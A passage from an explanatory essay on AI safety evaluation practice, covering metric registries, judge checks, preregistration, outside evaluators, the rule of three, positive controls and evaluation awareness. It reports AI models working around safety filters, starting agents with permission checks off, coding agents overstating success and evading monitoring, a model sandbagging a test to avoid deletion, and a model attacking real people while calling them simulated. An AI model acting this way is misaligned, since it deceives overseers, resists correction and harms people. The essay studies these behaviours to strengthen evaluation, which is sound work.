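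Human reviewers also disagree. Amazon researchers separately reviewed the same tasks by hand and flagged 24, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged.

The opposite error, passing an agent that failed, is more dangerous for a safety team. On CoworkerBench, the judge passed about 30% of the requirements that a human reviewer independently marked as failed. The judge had a precise list of requirements. Barres and colleagues also gave five models the logs without the list and asked only whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had failed. In 39% of the lapses they did not object to, they described the action that broke the requirement and approved of it.

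A platform should ask its log readers narrow questions, such as whether the agent tried to open a file outside its folder. It can also require them to quote the passage they rely on. In CoworkerBench, software searches the record for each quotation. A quotation it can't find counts against the judge but doesn't change the verdict. This catches invented evidence, but not evidence the judge overlooked.

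### False alarms and alert fatigue

Each automated check adds false alarms. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 comparisons a year and applies ten statistical checks to each. If nothing is wrong, Microsoft's threshold of 0.0005 produces about 5 false alarms a year. Vermeer's browser extension for finding mismatches used a threshold of 0.01, which produces about 100, and the usual 0.05 produces about 500. If 6% of comparisons have a real fault, as at Microsoft, that is only about 60 a year, so most alarms at the 0.05 threshold would be false.

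People who receive mostly false alarms learn to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The strict threshold reduces false alarms but misses smaller faults, though the worst-case calculation catches any that leave enough responses unscored to change the verdict. The platform can also group alarms that probably share a cause. Vermeer notes that mismatches in many unrelated experiments suggest a fault in the system, so if ten teams lose responses on the same morning, one engineer should investigate instead of ten. Recording how often each warning leads to a correction would show which warnings to improve or remove.

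Whether a check should block the score depends partly on how reliable the check is. A false block can delay a release, and frequent ones would encourage teams to test elsewhere. But teams can easily explain away a warning beside a score they like. Blocking therefore makes sense for exact comparisons that can't fail by chance, statistical checks with very strict thresholds, and missing responses that could change the verdict. Spotify already uses sample ratio mismatch as a quality metric that can stop a release.

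A platform could run its checks in this order:

1. Before the run, compare the snapshot, judge, time limits and other settings with the registered plan. Block the run if anything differs, including a leftover cap on the number of samples.
2. Search the prompts and scaffold for copies of the test items. Block the run if there is an exact match that the plan doesn't call for, and warn about close matches.
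3. Test every login and tool with a simple request whose result is known. Block the run if one fails, because the model would look less capable than it is.
4. Check that the latest A/A tests raised about the expected number of alarms. Block release decisions across the platform if they raised far too many, and warn if they raised far too few.
5. After the run, confirm that each model received every planned prompt and that scripted events took place. Void the affected runs and repeat them up to a fixed number of times.
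6. Recalculate the verdict with the missing responses counted in the least favourable way. Block the score if the verdict changes.
7. Compare the share of missing responses between the models, both overall and for each type of harm. Block the score if p is below 0.0005, and warn if it is between 0.0005 and 0.01.
8. Look for unusual patterns, such as a harmful rate of exactly zero, very short answers or a judge that gives every response the same label. Warn the team and have someone read a sample, because a safe model can also produce these patterns.
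9. Have a language model read the logs for specific faults, especially in the runs with reassuring results. Warn only, but block the score if a person confirms a fault that could change the verdict.

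## Who defines the metrics and who approves a release claim

A run can pass all these checks and still mislead, because software can confirm that the run followed its plan but not that the plan measured the right thing. Suppose two teams each report a "fraud harm rate" for the same 200 responses, of which the judge marked 14 as full help with fraud and 10 as partial help. One team counts only full help and reports 7%, while the other counts both and reports 12%. Neither team has made a mistake, but nobody can compare the two rates until someone decides what "fraud harm rate" means.

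### One definition for each metric

Companies that let everyone run A/B tests faced this problem early. At Airbnb, the data science and finance teams sometimes gave different answers to simple questions, such as which city had the most bookings the previous week. The company built a system called Minerva, where staff define each metric once in a shared code repository and colleagues review any change. Dashboards and A/B tests then use that definition.

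Even with a shared definition, a team can improve its own page in a way that hurts another team. At LinkedIn, a central team maintains the company-wide metrics, and product teams own the metrics for single products or features.

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes how Microsoft gives each metric a role in the decision. Most of its teams compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but base their decision on only a handful. Like Spotify, the company uses quality and guardrail metrics. It also uses a few overall metrics to show whether the change succeeded, and local metrics that track one feature and help explain the overall result.

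Local metrics are a poor basis for a release decision because they are easy to improve. A team can get more clicks on one element of a search page by taking them from the others. A safety team could likewise raise refusals of invoice fraud requests by making the model refuse every question about invoices.

A safety platform therefore needs some mandatory tests, which depend on the kind of product. For instance, every customer-facing model might have to pass tests for fraud and self-harm. Teams may add their own tests but can't remove the mandatory ones.

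Each metric also needs a version number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a three-part number such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second when evaluators add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a change that should alter the first part. For the report on its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, into open-ended questions. The new version may well be the better test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

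A metric should leave the approved list when its test items leak, when models reach its maximum score, or when its owner leaves and nobody takes over. The platform can keep the old scores readable but exclude them from new comparisons.

### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

Dmitriev and colleagues collected cases in which Microsoft's software calculated a metric correctly and people still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

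In one experiment, MSN changed its homepage so that links opened in a new browser tab. The average time to load the homepage rose by 8.32%, which seemed far too much for a one-line code change. With the old version, readers returned to the homepage with the back button, and their browsers reloaded it quickly from memory. With the new version, the homepage stayed open, so these fast reloads dropped out of the average.

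The average severity of harmful answers can mislead in the same way. Suppose a safety team scores mild harm as 1 and serious harm as 5. The old model gives 10 mildly harmful answers and 10 seriously harmful ones, for an average of 3.0. The new model gives the same 10 seriously harmful answers but 40 mildly harmful ones, so the average improves to 1.8 even though the model has become more harmful.

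In another MSN test, the team moved a group of links higher up the page. Clicks rose by 74%, but the number of times readers saw the links rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. Revenue went up, and the change was good.

A harmful rate per reply has the same weakness. Suppose each model has 1,000 conversations. The old model writes 2,000 replies, 60 of them harmful (3%). The new model asks more questions, so it writes 5,000 replies, 100 of them harmful (2%). The rate drops by a third even though the number of harmful replies rises by two-thirds. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always showing both counts beside a ratio.

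The third case is harder to spot. Bing tested a new ranking algorithm and split users by whether they had seen a certain kind of extra link. Visits per user rose significantly in both groups but not overall. The algorithm had changed who saw the links, and users who switched groups were less active than average in the group they left and more active than average in the one they joined, so both averages rose.

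The invented figures below show how the same effect could make a model look safer. The new model searches the web more often, and the 100 conversations that change groups have a harmful rate between the two groups' rates.

| Conversations | Harmful, old model | Harmful, new model |
|---|---|---|
| With a web search | 50 of 500 (10.0%) | 56 of 600 (9.3%) |
| Without a search | 10 of 500 (2.0%) | 4 of 400 (1.0%) |
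| All | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |

A team that shows only the first two rows can report an improvement in both groups when nothing has improved. To prevent this, Microsoft tests each segment for sample ratio mismatch and ignores the results if the sizes differ too much, as 500 and 600 do here. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that experimenters tend to make this mistake when they don't see the result they hoped for and keep dividing the users until they do.

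### An entry in a registry of safety evaluations

A registry can hold these definitions and warnings in one place. The entry below is invented and describes a test for the customer-service model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Fraud help, customer service, 3.1.0 |
| Harm measured | The model gives a customer usable help with deceiving someone for money |
| Claim a pass supports | On single requests in English, the new model gives harmful answers at most 2 percentage points more often than the model it replaces |
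| Claims it doesn't support | Safety in long conversations, in other languages, with tools, or against skilled attackers |
| Items | 1,200 sealed requests for each attempt, drawn at random from 6,000 that fraud investigators wrote |
| Calculation | Requests with a harmful answer, divided by all requests sent; partial help counts as harmful |
| Judge | Fixed snapshot and prompt; against human labels, it caught 171 of 190 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 8 of 410 harmless ones |
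| Threshold | The data must rule out a measured worsening of 1.7 points or more |
| Reason for threshold | With 100,000 fraud requests a month, 2 points means up to 2,000 more harmful answers, the most that the head of fraud risk will accept |
| Paired metric | Refusals of legitimate questions about fraud |
| Known failures | The judge misses politely worded advice; few items cover invoice fraud |
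| Owner | Fraud policy lead, who has no product launch targets |
| Status and expiry | Certified until 1 June 2027, or until the judge, items or harm policy changes |

The field for the claim does the most to prevent false reassurance. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. For example, a model's success at finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help a user whose own experiment has failed. If the platform prints the approved claim beside every score, a team can't easily turn "at most 2 points worse on single English requests" into "safe against fraud" on a slide.

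The paired metric follows Anthropic's advice to researchers applying for its grants. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks them to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harm. If only harm is measured, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

A reviewer who didn't write the test should try to find ways it fails before certifying an entry. The reviewer can run a positive control, calculate one score by hand from the raw responses, and read some items and labels. Until the entry is certified, the platform should mark the metric as experimental.

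### Checking the judge against people

The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators should report the result as two numbers, as in the entry above, because a single agreement rate can be misleading. If only 5% of responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time, even though it misses every harmful response.

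The invented judge catches 90% of harmful responses and flags about 2% of harmless ones. The measured difference between two models is therefore about 88% of the true difference. A true worsening of 2 points would appear as 1.8, which is why the entry sets the threshold at 1.7. These figures are also estimates. With 190 harmful responses, the 95% interval for the judge's detection rate runs from about 86% to 94%.

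Among the techniques the Network suggests is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automated ones:

estimated rate = (judge's rate on all responses) + (people's rate − judge's rate on a labelled sample).

Suppose the judge flags 5% of 2,000 responses. On a separate random sample of 200, it flags 10 and people mark 14 as harmful, because the judge misses five harmful responses and wrongly flags one harmless one. The corrected rate is 5% + (7% − 5%) = 7%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 points from the 200 human labels alone. A team working to a 2-point margin would still need far more labels.

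A judge can also fail by raising too many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Only 0.6% of its judges' flags pointed to real failures, so analysts spent their time on false alarms. The company softened its rubrics, chose a judge model for each metric, and required several runs of a judge to agree before flagging a message. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and all 21 judges still caught every example in a set of extreme failures.

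Every registry should have a set of extreme failures like that one, because it keeps an owner from reducing false alarms by making the judge miss obvious harm. But the examples were synthetic and extreme, so the perfect score says little about whether the judge catches subtler harm. If a judge flags a borderline response 80% of the time, three independent runs will all flag it only 51% of the time. On a release test, where missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm, an owner could instead flag a response if any run flags it, and have a person check it.

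### Which results count, and who may grant an exception

A result should support a release only if its metric has a current certified entry and the run is confirmatory, appears in the run register, and passes the validity checks. Other results can delay a release but never support one, as with red-teaming.

Favorable results may be worth checking with a second run. Bing repeats an experiment whenever a key metric improves. In one experiment, a measure of user satisfaction that rarely improves went up, with a p-value of 0.029. Bing ran the experiment again with twice the traffic, and the improvement disappeared. For the most serious harms, a safety platform could have the metric's owner rerun the deciding test on new test items and require both runs to pass.

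The team can also draft its claim before it has results. The International Network describes preregistration as approving both the experiments and a draft report before evaluators start work on the model. A draft with blanks for the numbers makes it harder to switch to a more flattering claim later.

Some exceptions will be reasonable, such as when the new model fixes a serious flaw in the previous one or a reviewer discovers that a test is broken. The metric's owner can declare a test faulty and order a corrected run, but has no authority to accept harm on the company's behalf. Only a senior person who is accountable for any harm, and whose targets don't depend on the launch, should be able to release a model that has failed a sound test.

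An exception that allows a release despite a failed test should name one model snapshot, give a reason, and have an expiry date. The dashboard should keep showing "failed, released under exception", because changing the label to "passed" would turn the failure into a passing baseline for the next model. It is also useful to count exceptions by test. If one test accounts for most of them, either its threshold is wrong or the company has stopped taking the harm it measures seriously.

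### When the team that wants to ship chooses the test

Statistical corrections can't correct for a team choosing a test that avoids its model's known weaknesses. Suppose the customer-service team has noticed that the model gives in to fraudsters after ten or more messages. The team preregisters a test of single requests, runs it once, and reports everything. The model passes, and the result is valid. Nothing in the run register looks wrong, because the team decided what to test before the first run.

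McCaslin and colleagues mention a similar problem in developers' public reports, where some companies give results only for models with safeguards already applied. Those results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. They also cite cases from other industries, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars.

The product team should describe how customers will use the model, including languages, tools and the usual length of conversations. A group outside the product's chain of command should use that description to choose tests from the registry, and record why it left any out. The product team may object in writing, since it often knows the product best, but the other group decides.

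A safety claim needs both a test and an explanation of why its results indicate safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have usually not given that explanation, particularly for biological and cyber threats, where the scores often look strong. If a registry requires a written reason for every threshold, someone has to give the explanation before the score is known.

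### What the published guidance covers

Much of the public guidance concerns tests of ability, so a platform that tests for harmful behaviour has to adapt it.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST released the guidance, NIST AI 800-2, as an initial public draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The International Network was still citing the draft in July. The guidance covers defining objectives, choosing and running tests, and reporting results. It recommends reporting qualified claims, which a registry's claim field would help teams do.

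Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends more attention to reliability, which improved much less than accuracy in more than 500 test runs with 14 models. The comment also points out that accuracy treats all failures alike, so returning a result in the wrong format counts as much as deleting a company's database. A safety registry has the same problem if it counts a vague hint about fraud and a complete plan for it as one harmful answer each.

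McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a checklist for public reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. Developers who follow it state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, whether they compared an automated grader with human graders, what evidence would overturn their conclusions, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party, whose statement then appears in the report. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a weak test thoroughly.

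Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is closer in subject to the fraud example. It recommends ways to design, run and report tests of how readily a model causes or contributes to harm, and how severe that harm would be. It acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that the model scored better on tests someone built.

According to the International Network, an appendix to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations by companies that sign the code to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the fraud test, internal validity would mean that the score reflects the model rather than a fault in the judge. External validity would mean that the score also holds for real customers, and reproducibility would mean that someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result.

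| Guidance | Most useful addition to a registry | Main limit for a safety platform |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft | Claims with stated qualifications | Focuses on ability |
| International Network, July 2026 | Human checks of judges; version numbers | Excludes refusal tests and interpretation of results |
| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | Results that would overturn the conclusion | Covers reporting, not the quality of the test |
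| Anthropic, November 2026 | Severity of harm as well as likelihood | One developer's own experience |
| EU Code of Practice | Three kinds of evidence that a test is sound | Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models |

### Evaluators from outside the company

An internal reviewer still works for the company that wants to release the model. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they have often lacked the information to check a developer's claims. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing in this field as rigorous third-party verification with deep, secure access to non-public information.

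In autumn 2026, companies began to give evaluators that kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes making embedded evaluators part of US law.

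Such evaluators could check things that do not appear in any public report. On a self-serve platform, they could read the run register, relabel a sample of responses, and look at the exceptions. They could also find out which tests the company considered and left out.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising this work around a developer's stated safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. Apollo designed the proposal for the risk that models covertly work against their developers, but it suits a registry well. The claim that a model is "safe against fraud" is hard to test, but evaluators can test the claim that it is "at most 2 points worse on single English requests" by writing their own requests and comparing the two models.

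Some developers already write their arguments in a form that could be tested this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". To test it, an evaluator would first have to agree with the company on how much harm counts as low.

If evaluators test only the claims a company writes, they can miss risks the company leaves out. For example, if the company claims nothing about fraud in long conversations, evaluators can confirm every claim without ever testing for that fraud. Evaluators should therefore be able to add their own claims or report that an important one is missing.

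Access also doesn't guarantee influence. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if decision-makers give their findings little weight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. These access arrangements are too new to show whether evaluators can stop or delay a release that a company wants.

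### Central control or open access

The strictest system would allow only certified tests on the platform, which would keep scores comparable. Safety testing across the industry has lacked a common standard, and *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that developers reported results on narrow and differing sets of tests. It cites a count of 102 published safety benchmarks, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

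Certification takes time. If teams submit ten new tests a week and reviewers can handle eight, the queue grows by about a hundred a year. Meanwhile, people find new ways to misuse models, and a team that discovers one should be able to test for it the same day. If the platform doesn't allow that, the team will run the test on a laptop instead and leave no record.

A single official test also gives everyone the same blind spot. Suppose any one fraud test has a 30% chance of missing a certain weakness. If three groups write separate tests and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is below 3%. If all three use the official test, the chance stays at 30%, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Variety would help less in practice because real tests share sources and judges, but the benefit is still a strong reason to keep some tests outside central control. The UK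 AI Security Institute similarly argues for having many evaluators approach the same risks from different angles.

Official metrics may also favour harms that are easy to score. The International Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards what machines can easily grade. A registry might end up with twenty tests for single harmful answers and none for whether a model slowly wins a lonely customer's trust, because nobody has built a reliable automated grader for that behaviour.

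Anyone should be able to write and run a test, but only centrally certified tests should count as evidence for a release. Reviewers should have a deadline for certifying tests, and they should review tests for newly discovered dangers first.

Sealed items make it harder for teams to optimise for the official score, but a team that knows the topics and the judge's style can still train for both. Every few months, the organisation can check for this by asking people who have never seen the certified test to write a new one for the same harm. If the official fraud score has fallen from 7% to 1% over several releases but the models still give harmful answers to 7% of requests in the new test, the owner should withdraw the certification and find out what the models have learned.

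## What a passed safety evaluation does not show

A dangerous model can pass a certified test that was run exactly as planned. Suppose the customer-service model can look up orders, so the team tests whether it will reveal one customer's address to another. The team runs 300 conversations and finds no leaks, and the dashboard displays "safe."

Batalis, a biochemist by training, describes a similar unsupported conclusion in laboratory work. A test shows that treated cells contain less of a protein, and the researcher concludes that the treatment suppresses its production. But the test measures only the amount of protein, and the cells may be breaking it down faster. The address test likewise measured only how many leaks the detector flagged. That number could be zero because the model protects addresses, because leaks are too rare to appear in 300 conversations, because the detector misses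 them, or because the model recognised the test.

### No failures in 300 trials

If each conversation has an independent probability p of a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 conversations without a leak, the true leak rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would get through the test without a leak about 5% of the time. This is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate at about 3/n after n conversations without a leak. The rule relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small.

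| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If the team finds one leak in 300 conversations, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the result is compatible with a leak rate of about 1.6%.

Some known misbehaviour is too rare for a test of 300 completions (single outputs from the model) to detect reliably. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found a few cases in which the model worked around safety filters or started other agents with permission checks turned off. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, according to the *System Card* (2026). Such a test would miss behaviour that rare at least 97% of the time.

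The rate also depends on what counts as one trial. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examines 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some agents seriously overstated their success and some evaded monitoring, and each behaviour occurred in about 2% of sessions. These rates are much higher than 0.01%, but the models and behaviours differ, and a session contains many completions. If a session contained 200 completions, each with a 0.01% chance of misbehaviour, about 2% of sessions would include at least one case.

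Near-duplicate prompts make the bound too optimistic. Suppose the team's 300 conversations are really 30 scenarios, each in ten wordings. A rough formula for the number of independent trials they are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of wordings per scenario and ρ measures how closely the results within a scenario agree. If they always agree, ρ is 1, the test is worth 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. With ρ at 0.5 it is worth about 55, and the bound is about 5.5%.

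Even with independent trials, the bound covers only conversations like those in the test. An attacker looks for unusual ones and can keep trying. By the rule of three, an attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability p has a 95% chance of at least one success after about 3/p attempts. In a November 2026 contest listed in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, attackers broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. This figure is only a guide because real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and repeat hopeless ideas.

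Gray Swan reports that 1,179 of 4,508 participants achieved a break. Most participants never succeeded, so a small in-house team that finds no breaks may simply have no one who can find them.

### Positive controls

A team can run a positive control to check whether its test would detect a bad model. In the address example, the team could tell a copy of the model to reveal addresses in 20 conversations and count how many of those leaks the detector flags. If it flags none, the clean result on the original model is no evidence that the model keeps addresses private.

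Suppose the detector flags 18 of 20 known leaks. Its estimated detection rate is then 90%, and allowing for missed leaks raises the upper bound on the leak rate from 1% to about 1.1%. But 18 out of 20 is also compatible with a detection rate of 72%, which would raise the bound to about 1.4%.

In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes exercises of this kind for its alignment audits, which look for signs that a model is pursuing harmful goals.

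| Model made to misbehave | Who or what looked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned and hard to catch | Human investigators | Found the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, with odd behaviours set by a system prompt | Automated audit | Caught 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, trained in a realistic variant of the production process | Automated audit | Rated all 4 as less aligned than the normal versions |
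| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it | A person with an automated agent | Caught 3 of 3 and flagged neither of 2 harmless models |

These results are encouraging, but they come from very few models. Detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and seven out of ten with a rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. In one of the three misses, the model was quietly doing poor research work, which people could mistake for a lack of ability. This miss is especially relevant to a platform because the same behaviour in a test of dangerous ability would look like a pass.

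The controls were also weaker than the model Anthropic wanted to clear. The company says it had not fully repeated the exercises on versions of its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection.

Known examples of misbehavior can serve as controls for a detector when no misbehaving model is available. UK AISI used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many its automated monitor missed, and described its published rates as lower bounds. A detector may miss more cases than such a check suggests, because people probably find the obvious ones first.

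A control should misbehave about as subtly and as rarely as the harm the team is worried about. A copy of the model that leaks an address in every conversation tests only the detector, while one that leaks on average once in 100 conversations tests the whole design, including the number of conversations. With a perfect detector, the team would catch the second copy about 95% of the time if it ran 300 conversations, but would miss it more often than not if it ran only 50.

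### Weak elicitation

Some safety tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. A team can get a reassuringly low score on these tests by testing badly. Elicitation means using better prompts, tools, scaffolds or extra training to bring out a model's full ability.

In one test in Anthropic's risk report, for example, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and a 300-fold speed-up corresponds to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, more than double its result in the standard set-up. The standard set-up alone would therefore have put the model below the 300-fold threshold. Anthropic concluded that current tools might be limiting the model's performance more than its own abilities were.

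Another test in the same report, which bears directly on the rule of three, measures whether a model can misbehave rarely enough to escape detection in testing but still do so in wide use. A model that deliberately misbehaved once in 10,000 conversations would pass a 300-conversation test about 97% of the time, then misbehave about 100 times in a million conversations. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because it judged that it had elicited this ability poorly. It was right to discount them, since it might otherwise have reported a low score as good news.

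When a team uses the logs to trace a failure to a truncated prompt, a broken tool, a refusal or a badly formatted answer, it can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would make the same fix. Only failures that remain after a serious attempt to fix them are evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Expert trials can also understate what a model can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the teams also reported significant trouble with their products and tools. Better tools might have produced better reports. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hadn't crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk. But he complains that nobody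 has said what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. As a positive control, a developer can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then ask the elicitation team to recover the ability without the password. If the team can't, its low scores for other models are weak evidence that those models lack the ability.

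Tests of a model's tendencies also need elicitation. When Anthropic compared how often different models misbehaved, it warned that some of the differences might exist because its researchers had not found the version of the scenario most likely to trigger misbehavior in each model.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an alignment test on a version of the model. The model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). At that rate, a team that ran 300 episodes and trusted only those without any sign of suspicion would have 12 left. Even if the model passed all 12, its true failure rate could still be 22%.

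Even those 12 might not be free of suspicion. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A platform that searches transcripts for phrases such as "this looks like a test" will therefore underestimate awareness, and a drop in such phrases may only mean that models mention their awareness less often.

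A model's awareness of being tested affects its score only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, where agents working on long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched.

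Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, with the correct purpose shifting performance one way and a wrong purpose shifting it the other. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often misidentified the purpose. A model's inference about what a test measures may therefore affect its behavior more than recognizing that it is being tested.

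Other experiments do find that awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Removing passages about being in a test made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting such passages made it less common. The effect was clear but incomplete, perhaps because the model could still suspect a test without writing it down.

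peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a single line to a scenario that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. A gate with a 10% limit would fail Fable 5.2 without the line and pass it with the line. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covers one scenario, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

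These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the added line revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence, and purpose is what mattered in the OpenAI study. Fable 5.2 may also be better than older models at using such a hint. Either way, evaluators have to measure the size of the effect for each new model.

In February 2026, Anthropic called models' ability to recognize that they are being tested the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. Its countermeasures included realistic system prompts and tools, a filter for implausible scenarios, and data from real internal use. Its researchers also suppressed internal activity that could lead the model to believe it was in a test, and ran most of the important evaluations with and without this change. The company concluded that the risk was adequately managed for Opus 4.6 but would remain a significant challenge.

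For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for cases where awareness of being evaluated influenced a decision. They found it in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model look better or worse. The criticism is fair, because a reader can't correct an audit result without knowing the direction of the error.

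A platform can measure part of the effect of a model recognising a test by running each scenario twice, with and without a clear sign that it is a test, in random order. Comparing transcripts where the model suspects a test with those where it doesn't is less reliable, since the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. But if the model recognises both versions as tests, their scores can match even though it would behave differently with customers, and only data from real use can reveal that difference.

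A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation doesn't excuse a failure. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In its own review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions.

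Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. At a release gate, a failure should therefore count in full whether or not the output mentioned a possible test, and a pass should count for less when the model had probably detected the test.

### Conditions outside the test

Batalis gives the example of a drug that slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells. The result may not hold for other lung cancer cells, and in a living patient the drug may never reach the tumour. The experiment is still sound, but it can't support the claim that the drug treats lung cancer.

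A safety evaluation result for an AI model may not hold when the model is used in a different product. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A pass with those instructions is little evidence of how the model will behave for a customer who uses it without them.

Companies should treat good results as cautiously as bad ones. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards was tested on running influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. A low score against simulated people should also be called inconclusive.

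Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is already using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. A test of the final model does not examine the earlier internal use or these controls.

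### When a safety score mostly measures ability

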